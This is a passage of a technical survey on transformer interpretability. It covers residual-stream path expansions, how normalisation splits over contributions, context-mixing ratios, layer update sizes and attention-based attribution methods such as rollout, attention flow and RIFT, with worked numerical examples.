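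The idea of many paths comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, unrolled a network of $n$ residual blocks into $2^n$ paths, since the input can pass through or skip each block. Removing almost any single block from a trained 54-block network had no noticeable effect on performance, while removing any layer from VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing ten blocks from the residual network left only about a thousandth of the paths, but the error rate was still around 0.2.

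Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths don't depend strongly on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Their formula is the treeified one, which applies later blocks to sums, so it doesn't make the output a sum of paths. The deletions show that these networks tolerate damage, but any block could still contain a neuron like the one above, and deleting one path into that neuron would change the other path's effect.

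### What a correct series looks like

A sum over paths is possible if we accept more complicated terms. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived one for residual networks using a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. For two blocks $F_1$ and $F_2$ and an input $z$, the second block's contribution is:

$$F_2\big(z + F_1(z)\big) = F_2(z) + F_2'(z)\,F_1(z) + \tfrac12 F_2''(z)\,F_1(z)^2 + \dots$$

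The term that links the two blocks is $F_2'(z)F_1(z)$, not $F_2(F_1(z))$ as in the false expansion. For example, if $z = 1$, $F_1(z) = z$ and $F_2(z) = z^2$, the network computes $1 + 1 + (1+1)^2 = 6$, and the series gives $1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6$. The false expansion gives 4 because it omits the cross term in the square, which is twice the product of the original input and the first block's output.

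With more blocks, the later terms involve all the higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn describe them as much harder to interpret. A series around one point also can't represent a ReLU on both sides of its kink. If the neuron is off at $z$, all its derivatives there are zero, so even with infinitely many terms the series won't predict that a later addition switches the neuron on. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) uses several centres instead. It splits a two-block network into four paths from input to output by expanding the second block around the embedding and around the first block's output. The choice of centres is another convention, and the terms depend on it.

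### Additive but not linear

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", since each layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what it is supposed to be linear in. A late vector is linear in the contributions before it, because it is their sum. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, we could also predict by some simple rule how adding a vector $v$ at layer 10 changes the stream at layer 20. But $v$ may alter every contribution after layer 10, so the old sum no longer applies.

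Hewitt adds that this kind of linearity doesn't depend on residual connections. In a network without them, the current vector is still a linear combination of all the layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. By this standard, every neural network would be deeply linear.

This is algebraically correct, but the difference in weights matters. In a residual network, layer 3's contribution remains a term in the final sum, so we can separate its direct effect on the logits from its effects through later layers. Without residual connections, layer 3 can act only through layer 4. Elhage and colleagues' virtual weights, which multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix, likewise connect any two layers in a network with residual connections, but only neighbouring layers in a network without them. Additivity therefore helps somewhat in analysing direct effects,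 but not in analysing what happens after an intervention, which was Hewitt's main concern.

One step in the argument depends on the architecture. Hewitt writes the MLP layer as $\text{Norm}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$, with normalisation at the end, and concludes that its contribution isn't even linear in the activations of its own neurons. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, write out the usual pre-norm update, in which nothing follows $W_2$. The contribution is then:

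$$m = b_2 + \sum_k n_k\, w_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is the matching column of $W_2$. Each neuron adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, so in plain pre-norm models the write is linear in the activations. Hewitt's formula does fit designs such as Peri-LN, which normalise both before and after each part of a layer. The correction doesn't make the write linear in the tokens, because $n_k$ still depends on them nonlinearly. Hewitt already acknowledges this and calls a linear write of this kind only mildly interesting.

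Hewitt's practical conclusion still holds after the correction. Adding a vector to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easier to learn. But researchers know this from experiments and can't deduce it from the architecture.

### Splitting normalisation over its inputs

Normalisation is less of an obstacle than it looks, because most of it is linear. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed this for LayerNorm as part of a method for measuring how much positions mix. In symbols, with $m(y)$ for the mean, $s(y)$ for the standard deviation, $\gamma$ for the gain and $\beta$ for the offset, LayerNorm is:

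$$\text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Now let $y$ be a sum of contributions, $y = \sum_j y_j$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the numerator splits into one part per contribution, and multiplying by $\gamma$ keeps the parts separate:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

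This split is exact for one run of the model, and it also works for RMSNorm. But every share has the same denominator, $s(y)$, which depends on the whole sum, so the shares don't predict what would happen if one contribution were missing.

A small example with RMSNorm shows the difference. Suppose two contributions, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 6)$, add up to $(1, 7)$. The root mean square of this vector is 5, so the output is $(0.2, 1.4)$. The second contribution's share of that output is $(0, 1.2)$, so it seems to have no effect on the first entry. But if we remove it, the remaining vector $(1, 1)$ has a root mean square of 1, so the output becomes $(1, 1)$ and the first entry rises from 0.2 to 1.

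Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They computed each attention head's share of the correct token's logit with the final LayerNorm's scale fixed, and compared it with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output before that LayerNorm. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the true change. A fixed-scale share is therefore a poor estimate of how removing a head would change the logit, even before accounting for the head's effect on later layers.

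Some neurons appear to act mainly by changing the scale that normalisation divides by. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally, so without normalisation they would barely change the probabilities. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, one neuron at a time, and the model's loss changed. The effect disappeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm. A list of shares calculated with the scale held fixed would therefore miss most of what these neurons do.

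### Removing normalisation altogether

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) introduced the method used to make the version without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying standard deviation with a fixed average, one LayerNorm block at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. Replacing all the blocks at once ruined the model. With the gradual method, loss on a filtered set of texts rose by 0.03 to 0.10, depending on model size. The new models were overconfident, and the largest one failed badly on a few unusual texts.

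Kanavalau and colleagues gradually removed normalisation while training small models of 1 to 30 million parameters. Removing it inside the layers raised the loss by about 0.7 to 1.5%. The final normalisation was harder to remove because it stops the model from lowering its loss just by making the last vector longer. Without it, the logits grew rapidly unless an extra training penalty kept the vector's length stable. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisation steps from a model of GPT-2's scale, which raised the loss by 0.0087. That model also used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give a position a weight of exactly zero.

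Once the scale is a constant, the following matrix can absorb it, and the shares calculated with a fixed scale become exact. In GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, the 49% error fell to zero. However, Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching a value, was about as inaccurate as before. They had expected LayerNorm to be a major cause of the errors, but concluded that the model's other nonlinear parts, the MLP layers and the attention patterns, were probably responsible.

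### Addition in Llama-3

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied how much of a model's work happens after the last necessary movement, using the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. The prompts asked for the sum of two numbers of up to three digits, with answers from 200 to 999. Llama-3 has a single token for each of these answers, so it had to produce the whole sum in one step, at the last position.

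Yan first ran the model on two prompts with different sums and copied vectors from one run into the other. At each layer, the experiment replaced either the stream at the last position or the streams at all the other positions. It counted a success if the model then gave the first prompt's answer:

| Stream replaced after layer | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
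| 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

The earlier positions determine the answer up to layer 16, and the last position determines it from layer 17 on. In a second experiment, Yan took prompts that the model normally answers correctly and set the output of every attention layer to zero from some layer to the end. Removing attention from layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about 0%, but removing it from layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more.

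Yan's text and results table differ by one layer. The text describes removing attention from layer 17 onwards as harmless, but the table gives about 0% for that case. The table is more plausible because it agrees with the patching experiment. If control passes to the last position between the outputs of layers 16 and 17, the attention in layer 17 must do the copying. The mismatch may be a numbering error, since the main text numbers the layers from 1 to 32 while the appendix describes runs that end at layer 31.

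On the table's figures, the last 15 of the 32 layers need no movement between positions for this task. Any necessary work they do takes place within the last position, so a record of movements would miss it. These layers don't necessarily compute the sum, though. The patching experiment shows that the vector at the last position determines the answer after layer 17, but not what form the information takes. The vector might contain the two numbers, which the later MLP layers still have to add, or it might already contain the sum, which the later layers only turn into logits. Yan did not remove the MLP layers to find out, and says the study doesn't explain how earlier layers compute carries.

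Further experiments show that the later layers represent the answer in a form that depends on context. Yan looked for directions in the stream that represent a digit of the answer and used them to change the answer, for example from 423 to 453. A direction learned from sums with one hundreds digit usually failed on sums with another, but worked after a suitable rotation. Directions for the sum of the two last digits also became less similar across contexts, with their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) falling from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. Adding the same vector therefore has different effects in different sums, as expected from Hewitt's argument. Attention was still running during these measurements, so they don't show that the MLP layers alone caused the change.

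## How much of a position's vector comes from other positions?

In BERT-base, an early and widely studied transformer, about 19% of what an attention block outputs at a position comes from other positions, and the rest comes from the position's own vector. Kobayashi and colleagues obtained this figure with the method they used to split LayerNorm over its inputs. The method compares the lengths of vectors within one layer, so the figure doesn't measure how much context a vector contains after many layers or how much the model's output depends on that context.

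### The context-mixing ratio

BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text, so its heads can read later positions as well as earlier ones. It also normalises after each addition to the stream.

Kobayashi and colleagues split the normalised output of the attention block at position $t$ into two vectors. The first, $c_t$, collects everything that the heads copy from other positions. The second, $p_t$, collects everything that comes from position $t$ itself, through the residual connection and through heads that read their own position. The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two:

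$$r_t = \frac{\lVert c_t \rVert}{\lVert c_t \rVert + \lVert p_t \rVert}$$

If $c_t$ has length 2 and $p_t$ has length 8, the ratio is 20%. The study compared this measure with four simpler ones on 992 passages from Wikipedia:

| What the estimate includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that the heads write | 85.2% | 84.4% |
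| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection measured | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation measured | 18.8% | 16.2% |

RoBERTa is a later masked model with a similar design. The assumption in the third row comes from attention rollout, which traces influence through several layers. The estimate falls by more than half when the size of the residual connection is measured rather than assumed.

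The figure in the first row is high partly because the texts are long. The passages average 122 tokens, so a head that spread its weight evenly would put more than 99% of it on other positions. On film-review sentences, which average 25 tokens, the first estimate for BERT-base fell to 92.5%, while the last one hardly changed, at 18.5%. The full ratio also varied widely around its average, from 1.3% to 61.3% for individual tokens.

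Among the BERT models, those with more layers generally mixed less in each layer. The average mixing ratio was 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has 2 layers, and 14.9% in BERT-large, which has 24. RoBERTa didn't follow this trend, as its large version had a higher ratio (19.7%) than its base version.

A low ratio per layer can still add up to a lot of mixing. If each layer of BERT-base kept 81.2% of what was already at a position, and nothing copied elsewhere returned, about 8% of the original would be left after 12 layers. The same calculation gives 39% for BERT-tiny and 2% for BERT-large, so the deepest model mixes the most in total despite mixing the least per layer. This rough approximation treats lengths as if they were weights and ignores the MLP layers, so only the ordering of the models is reliable.

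### Why the ratio is low in masked models

Kobayashi and colleagues gave two reasons why the heads' output is short compared with the stream. First, the heads' value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors. Combined over all heads, they multiply the length of a random vector by 0.88 on average in BERT-base, but by 1.86 in BERT-tiny. Second, heads often put large attention weights on positions whose value vectors are short, so most of the attention weight adds little to the output.

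But shrinking can't be the whole explanation. RoBERTa-base has a lower mixing ratio than BERT-base, even though its matrices stretch a random vector to 1.30 times its length.

The training task probably matters too. Most tokens in a passage are visible, and at those positions a masked model only has to reproduce the token, which it can do well by preserving the vector. At hidden positions the model must use the context, and the ratio there was 19–30% in the middle and later layers of BERT-base, compared with 15–20% overall. BERT-base also mixed more context into common words than into rare ones. This tendency was stronger in BERT-large, but absent or reversed in the smaller models.

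A decoder such as GPT-2 has to predict a new token at every position, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages as in BERT. The BERT results are mainly of historical interest, but the warning that attention weights are a poor measure of how much a vector changes still applies.

### Including the rest of the layer

The ratio covers each layer only up to the first normalisation, before the MLP layer. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) added the second residual connection and second normalisation of each BERT layer to the analysis. They then combined the layers with a version of attention rollout and ranked the input tokens by their contribution to a classification. They evaluated the ranking against gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each input would alter the output.

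On a sentiment task, the estimate's correlation with the gradient ranking was 0.73 when it included vector lengths and the residual connection but no normalisation. Adding only the first normalisation reduced the correlation to −0.21, and adding both raised it to 0.77. The second normalisation appears to partly undo the first because a few entries of the two learned gains are extreme in opposite directions.

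This casts some doubt on the 18.8% figure, which includes only the first normalisation. But the problem mainly affects which positions the influence is attributed to, rather than the overall level, since leaving out normalisation still gives only 22.3%. Gradients are an imperfect standard of comparison because they too only estimate influence.

GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the MLP layer because its nonlinear function doesn't split over a sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, filled this gap with integrated gradients, a standard rule for dividing an output among its inputs. Suppose a neuron's input $s$ is a sum of shares $z_j$, one from each position. The rule raises all the shares together from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each along the way:

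$$\text{share}_j = z_j \int_0^1 \sigma'(\alpha s)\, d\alpha = z_j\,\frac{\sigma(s)}{s}$$

The second step requires $\sigma(0) = 0$, which is true of ReLU. The shares then add up exactly to the neuron's output, and each is proportional to the corresponding share of the input. For the neuron that needs both A and B, the rule gives the same split as recording that the neuron is on. This split is exact for one run but predicts the effect of an intervention poorly, because removing either token alone turns the neuron off.

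The factor $\sigma(s)/s$ differs from neuron to neuron. If a neuron is off, its inputs contribute nothing to the output through that neuron. An MLP layer can thus strengthen one earlier position's contribution and weaken another's, even though it reads neither position directly.

The 2023 study measured this in 11 masked models and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. For each layer, it ranked all pairs of positions by how much one contributed to the other, before and after each component, and reported one minus the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 0 means the ranking stayed the same. The MLP layers scored 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while normalisation averaged 0.27 and 0.38 in the same models. The pairs that MLP layers strengthened most were often pieces of the same word, parts of a multi-word expression, or repetitions of a word. How often two tokens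 occur together in ordinary text explained almost none of the strengthening.

Later steps reversed much of the change. In most layers the vector that bypasses the MLP layer was more than twice as long as the MLP layer's output, so adding the two restored much of the original ranking. The next normalisation restored more of it by shrinking a few dimensions in which the MLP output had extreme values. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest gains, about 8 of GPT-2's 768, the MLP score fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Almost the entire measured effect therefore came from dimensions that the model scales down before the next layer.

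### How far each layer moves the vector

The measurements so far concern copying, but displacement covers everything that moves the vector, including the MLP layers' output. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) divided the length of each layer's whole update by the length of the stream before it, for decoders from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters.

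The first few layers and the last one made much larger relative updates than the layers between them. In most models, the updates became smaller in the later layers. The updates were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers, and later pointed increasingly in the same direction as the stream. Csordás and colleagues had earlier reported the same general pattern, and found that skipping later layers affected predictions less than skipping earlier ones.

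The angle of an update matters as much as its length. An update that is 20% as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the vector by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2%. An update of the same length that points along the stream lengthens it by 20% without turning it. The next normalisation removes this extra length from its output, but the stream itself stays longer, so later updates of a given size turn it less. The late updates therefore turn the stream even less than their size suggests.

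In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, making it almost five times as long. If nothing cancels a contribution from layer 5, it keeps its absolute length, but by layer 41 its length relative to the stream has fallen to about a fifth of what it was.

The growth rate alone doesn't determine how far the vector moves. An update that lengthens the stream by 4.5% is 4.5% as long as the stream if it points the same way, but about 30% as long if it is at right angles to the stream.

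Each layer receives an input normalised to a standard size, so growth does not follow automatically from adding the layers' outputs together. Later layers must produce longer outputs from inputs of the same length. In GPT2-XL, the OV matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and MLP layers 30 to 43 produce increasingly long outputs from random inputs of a fixed size.

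One conjectured reason is that overshadowing old information is easier than erasing it. To erase a contribution, a layer would have to write its exact negative, but the layer's normalised input doesn't include the stream's true scale. The growth pattern also varies between models, with the stream growing faster than exponentially in GPT-2 Small but shrinking over the last two layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

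Curth and colleagues also compared update lengths with a causal test. Their prompts were short stories about family relations, and the model had to combine 2 to 10 of these relations to say how two people were related. For the causal test, they changed one relation in a story and ran the model on both versions. They then copied a single vector from the original run into the run on the changed story and measured how far this restored the original prediction. By varying the layer and position of the copied vector, they could see at which layers information left the changed word and reached the final position.

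With longer chains, the information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. It also began to reach the final position earlier in stories that originally contained only siblings, but not in stories with more varied relations. The update lengths barely reflected these differences. For longer chains, they were slightly larger in some layers when averaged over all positions, but not at the final position, where the model has to produce the answer.

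### Attention, MLP layers and the spread of a prompt

Another measure of displacement looks at all positions together. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, subtracted the average vector of a prompt from the vector at each position and computed how the remainders vary together. This gives a table with a row and a column per position. Its eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one as $p_1, p_2, \dots$, say how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The effective rank turns them into a single number:

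$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

If two directions share the variation equally, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% of it and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4. Effective rank describes how varied the vectors at a prompt's positions are, not how complex any one vector is.

Across 14 decoders and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank started high, fell to a minimum partway through the network and rose again towards the end. In all six settings that Eliasof examined, attention raised the effective rank at the minimum and the MLP layer lowered it.

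This is the opposite of what the word "mixing" suggests, since averaging vectors makes them more alike. Earlier theoretical work by Dong and colleagues showed that attention without residual connections quickly drives all positions towards a single direction. In a real model, however, attention adds its output to each position's existing vector, and different positions can receive different outputs. An MLP layer can make a prompt's vectors less varied without any communication between positions, for example by writing a very long vector at one position, whose direction would then dominate the variation. Eliasof's result doesn't establish which mechanism is responsible.

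Eliasof describes the three phases as a spread-out start, compression, and re-expansion into a form suited to comparing the answers. The first two don't depend on the model having to choose an answer, since the compression was almost identical when the model was told only to inspect the options. Compression can peak well before the middle of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B it peaked about 11% of the way through, while the correct answer was easiest to read from the residual stream at about 74%. The compression develops during training, as Pythia-410M showed almost none of it at initialisation.

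### Positions as points on a path

Some researchers analyse the path of a position's vector through the layers as a dynamical system, in which a rule determines each state from the one before. An attractor is a set of states that nearby paths approach, and its basin is the set of starting points whose paths approach it. Fernando and Guitchounts describe attractor-like behaviour in low-dimensional projections of the residual stream.

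A natural test for an attractor is to push a vector off its path and see whether it comes back. In a transformer, the residual connection preserves the push unless later layers write something that cancels it, so a true return would be evidence that the layers correct errors. But the vector can also seem to return because the push becomes smaller relative to a growing stream. In GPT2-XL, a push at layer 5 that no layer corrected would look about 80% smaller by layer 41. Two paths can also meet in a two-dimensional projection while remaining far apart in the full space.

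A more basic limit is that a path shows only the total displacement, so researchers have to intervene on the model to separate what the attention heads copied from what the MLP layers computed.

Nishikawa and colleagues suppressed attention from a chosen layer upwards in the 24-layer model Pythia-410M. They use "basin" in a weaker sense, for a set of states that lead to the same output. They don't claim to have found true attractors, because every layer applies a different rule and the process ends after 24 steps. In their interpretation, attention moves the whole sequence into a region that leads to one output, and the MLP layers then refine each position within that region.

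Part of the evidence comes from the last position. Nishikawa and colleagues switched off either all attention outputs or all MLP outputs from a chosen layer to the end, and recorded the new rank of the token the model had originally ranked first. Switching off the MLP layers from an early layer on made that token drop in rank by several orders of magnitude. Switching off attention made it drop much less.

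The study shows results for only two prompts. One ends "to use this technique when", and a plausible next word there may need little information from the rest of the sentence. For the earlier positions, the researchers tracked the gap between the top two logits and the uncertainty of the prediction, but both can stay the same while the predicted token changes. They also set no threshold for when an output counts as stable. These observations fit the two-stage picture but don't establish it as a general account of how transformers work.

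### Why a small contribution can have a large effect

All the length-based measures share a weakness, because a vector's effect on later layers depends on its direction as well as its length. Those layers multiply the stream by matrices, each of which is sensitive to some directions and nearly insensitive to others.

In a simplified model with no final normalisation, the stream has two entries and the only possible next tokens are "are" and "is". The logit of "are" is the first entry plus four times the second, and the logit of "is" is the first entry minus four times the second. If the stream is $(10, 0)$, both logits are 10 and each token has a probability of 50%. If a head then copies the vector $(0, 0.5)$ from "keys", the logits become 12 and 8, and the probability of "are" rises to 98%. The copied vector makes up less than 5% of the total by length, but it decides the prediction because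 $(10, 0)$ raises both logits equally.

Nonlinear steps can magnify a small contribution further. A short vector may be just enough to switch on a neuron, which then writes a long one. It may also change a query or a key, so that a later head reads from a different position and copies different information. In an induction head, the trace of the previous token only has to make one key match the query, and the head can then copy a vector much longer than that trace.

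Eliasof replaced one of the candidate answers in a prompt with another of the same number of tokens, then copied only the replacement's vectors into the run on the original prompt. Copying them at the point of greatest compression made the replacement the model's preferred answer in about one example in ten. Eliasof also ran control interventions, some of which changed the vectors by the same amount without carrying the replacement's content. In 70 of 72 planned comparisons, the replacement's vectors raised the preference for the replacement reliably more than the controls did.

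This weakens an explanation that Kobayashi and colleagues based on the low mixing ratio in BERT. Other researchers had found that removing or flattening the attention patterns of many heads did little harm to performance, and in 2021 they suggested that this was because attention contributes so little to each vector. That may be true of many heads, but it doesn't follow from the lengths alone. In Yan's addition experiments, Llama-3-8B could do without attention in its last 15 layers, but not in the layer before them as well, however short that layer's attention output was compared with the stream.

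## Can a token's influence be traced as a route through the layers?

We can trace a token's influence through the layers well enough to predict which tokens an answer depends on, at least when the model only has to find the answer in a short text. One recent method does this by using the attention weights alone to pick a single path for each token. But the path doesn't show what the model computed. Blocking the path may also leave the answer unchanged, because the same information can arrive by another one.

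### A graph of attention weights

Following information from layer to layer requires a graph with one node for each position after each layer. An edge runs from position $i$ after one layer to position $j$ after the next if $j$ can read $i$. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, gave these edges the following weights:

$$c_\ell(j,i) = \tfrac12\big(\bar a^{\,\ell}_{ji} + \delta_{ji}\big)$$

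Here $\bar a^{\,\ell}_{ji}$ is the attention weight in layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, and $\delta_{ji}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, this is $\tfrac12(A + I)$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The factor of one half makes the weights into each node sum to one, but it also assumes that attention and the residual connection count equally. The context-mixing ratio in BERT suggests that attention's share is much smaller.

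Abnar and Zuidema proposed two scores based on this graph. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the output position and sums the products over all paths, which is equivalent to multiplying the layers' matrices together. Attention flow treats each edge as a pipe whose capacity is the edge's weight, and computes the largest possible flow from the token to the output. A single path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity.

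They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and decided whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct class changed. They then compared each method's ranking of the tokens with the ranking by change in probability, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70, against 0.29 for the raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the methods with gradients instead, no method exceeded 0.14.

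### Why early tokens score highest in decoders

In Abnar and Zuidema's model, each position could attend to positions before and after it. They warned that in a decoder, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, both scores would favour the first tokens. They recommended correcting for the number of positions each position can attend to.

Counting paths shows how large this bias can be. A path from a token $k$ positions back has to move forward by $k$ positions in total, and it can divide those steps among the $L$ layers in any way. The number of possible paths is:

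$$\binom{k+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a two-layer model, the previous token has two paths to the output, since the move can happen in either layer, and the token before that has three. In a 28-layer model, the previous token has 28 paths, while a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) proved in *RIFT* that if all edges had equal weight, attention rollout for a token $k$ positions back would be proportional to its number of paths, and attention flow would be proportional to $k+1$.

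Real attention weights are far from equal, but the bias remains. In 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. This is partly because all flow enters the output position through the last layer's edges, and flow from a given token can use only the edges that start at its position or later. An earlier token can therefore use every edge that a later token can, plus a few more. Rollout's bias was weaker, but the correlation between its scores and closeness to the answer was still between −0.54 and −0.91. Jin and colleagues tested only the standard versions of both scores, without the correction that Abnar and Zuidema had recommended.

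### The path of least resistance

RIFT, which Jin and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses the same graph but scores each token by its single best path. The name stands for Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers, because the method treats each weight as an electrical conductance:

1. Give each edge the resistance $1/c$. An edge of weight 0.5 has resistance 2, and an edge of weight 0.01 has resistance 100.
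2. Add up the resistances along a path, which has one edge per layer.
3. For each token, find the path to the answer position $t$ with the lowest total.
4. Take one divided by that total as the token's score.

Nobody has to list all the paths. Let $B_\ell(i)$ be the lowest resistance from position $i$ after layer $\ell$ to position $t$ after the last layer. After the last layer, $B_L(t)$ is zero and the value for every other position is infinite. The method then works down one layer at a time:

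$$B_{\ell-1}(i) = \min_{j \ge i}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(j,i)} + B_\ell(j)\right], \qquad \text{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{B_0(s)}$$

One such pass scores every token in a prompt and takes a few milliseconds.

The earlier attention-only example, with three positions and two layers, is small enough to score by hand. Head 1 attends to the previous position, and head 2, at position 3, attends equally to positions 2 and 3. In layer 2, staying at position 3 has weight ¾ and resistance 1.33, while moving there from position 2 has weight ¼ and resistance 4. In layer 1, every edge on a path from position 1 or 2 to position 3 has resistance 2. The best path from position 2 to position 3 therefore moves in layer 1, for a total resistance of 3.33, rather than in layer 2, for a total of 6. The only path from position 1 goes through position 2 and has a total resistance of 6.

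| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Attention flow | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| RIFT | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the second entry of the final vector | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All three methods rank position 1 last, yet it contributes twice as much as position 2 to the second entry of the output. The methods miss this because the graph is built from attention weights and leaves out the OV matrices. In this example, the two heads' OV matrices together turn position 1's vector, $(1, 2)$, into $(0, 4)$.

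### How well RIFT predicts influence

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with up to 4 billion parameters, using 576 held-out prompts. In 448 of these, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M", sometimes by way of a second record. The other 128 asked for one word from a Wikipedia paragraph. In each prompt, they picked 12 tokens, replaced each one in turn with a random token of the same kind, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They did this twice with different replacements and averaged the sizes of the changes.

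They had expected a different score to work, one that lets current spread over all paths. In a first round of experiments, that score reflected little except position, while the best single path predicted the effects well. They then fixed their comparisons in advance and ran them on new prompts.

RIFT's average correlation with the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the model and task. None of the three baselines chosen in advance (distance from the answer, rollout and attention flow) exceeded 0.37 in any setting. Replacement effects are noisy, since two different replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first of the 12 tokens in 115 of 128 prompts.

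This is good evidence that attention weights can show which tokens matter, but much of the success comes from finding the right record. On the lookup tasks, simply marking the tokens of the relevant records would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, while RIFT reached 0.52 to 0.63. Among the remaining tokens, whose effects were small, RIFT's correlation was 0.19 to 0.33.

The output of an attention-only model with fixed attention patterns is exactly a sum over all paths. Each term includes a product of OV matrices, which can shrink a contribution or make it cancel another. Rollout replaces each product with a positive number, so the contributions of trillions of weak paths can only add up. This may be why a single path predicts better than rollout's sum. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that the relevant content travels along a few strong paths.

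### Does the model copy the answer in one jump?

For the token that holds the answer, the best path had a single jump in 94–100% of prompts. The path stayed at the token's own position for some layers, then moved to the answer position and stayed there. On the lookup tasks, the jump in the two smaller Qwen3 models was usually at layer 20 of 28. This single jump to the answer position looks like direct evidence for the routing account.

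However, RIFT's cost rule itself makes single jumps likely. Staying at a position costs between 1 and 2 per layer, whereas a jump costs 2 divided by the attention weight. If staying costs 2 and the answer position gives the token a weight of 0.1 in some layer, a single jump costs 20, and one more layer of staying brings the total to 22. Two jumps with equal weights in those two layers would have a lower total cost only if each weight were above about 0.18. A model could therefore pass information through an intermediate position and still have a single jump as its best path. Blocking the jump would test whether the model relies on it, but Jin and colleagues did not do this, and they describe layer 20 only as a candidate.

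The path may also matter less than it seems. A much simpler score, the largest attention weight that the answer position gives a token in any layer, trailed RIFT by only 0.03 to 0.20.

The tasks also suited an account based on movement. Every answer was a letter or word already in the prompt, so the model could copy it, and the graph has no MLP layers that could have produced anything else. In the Llama-3 addition study, by contrast, the answer did not have to appear in the prompt, so a path from each number to the last position could be correct without explaining the addition.

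RIFT's scores also don't depend on which answer the model gives. The token "keys" would get the same score whether we were explaining the logit of "are" or "is", and the score doesn't show whether a token supports an answer or counts against it. When Jin and colleagues kept the sign of each replacement's effect, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47, though the baselines did worse.

### Weighting edges by what they carry

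A path becomes more informative if its edges reflect the vectors that the heads write. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) developed such a method, called ALTI-Logit, which splits the attention output at the last position into one vector per source position. Multiplying the vector from position $j$ by the unembedding column for a word $w$ gives $\Delta_\ell(w \leftarrow j)$, the amount position $j$ adds to the logit of $w$ in layer $\ell$.

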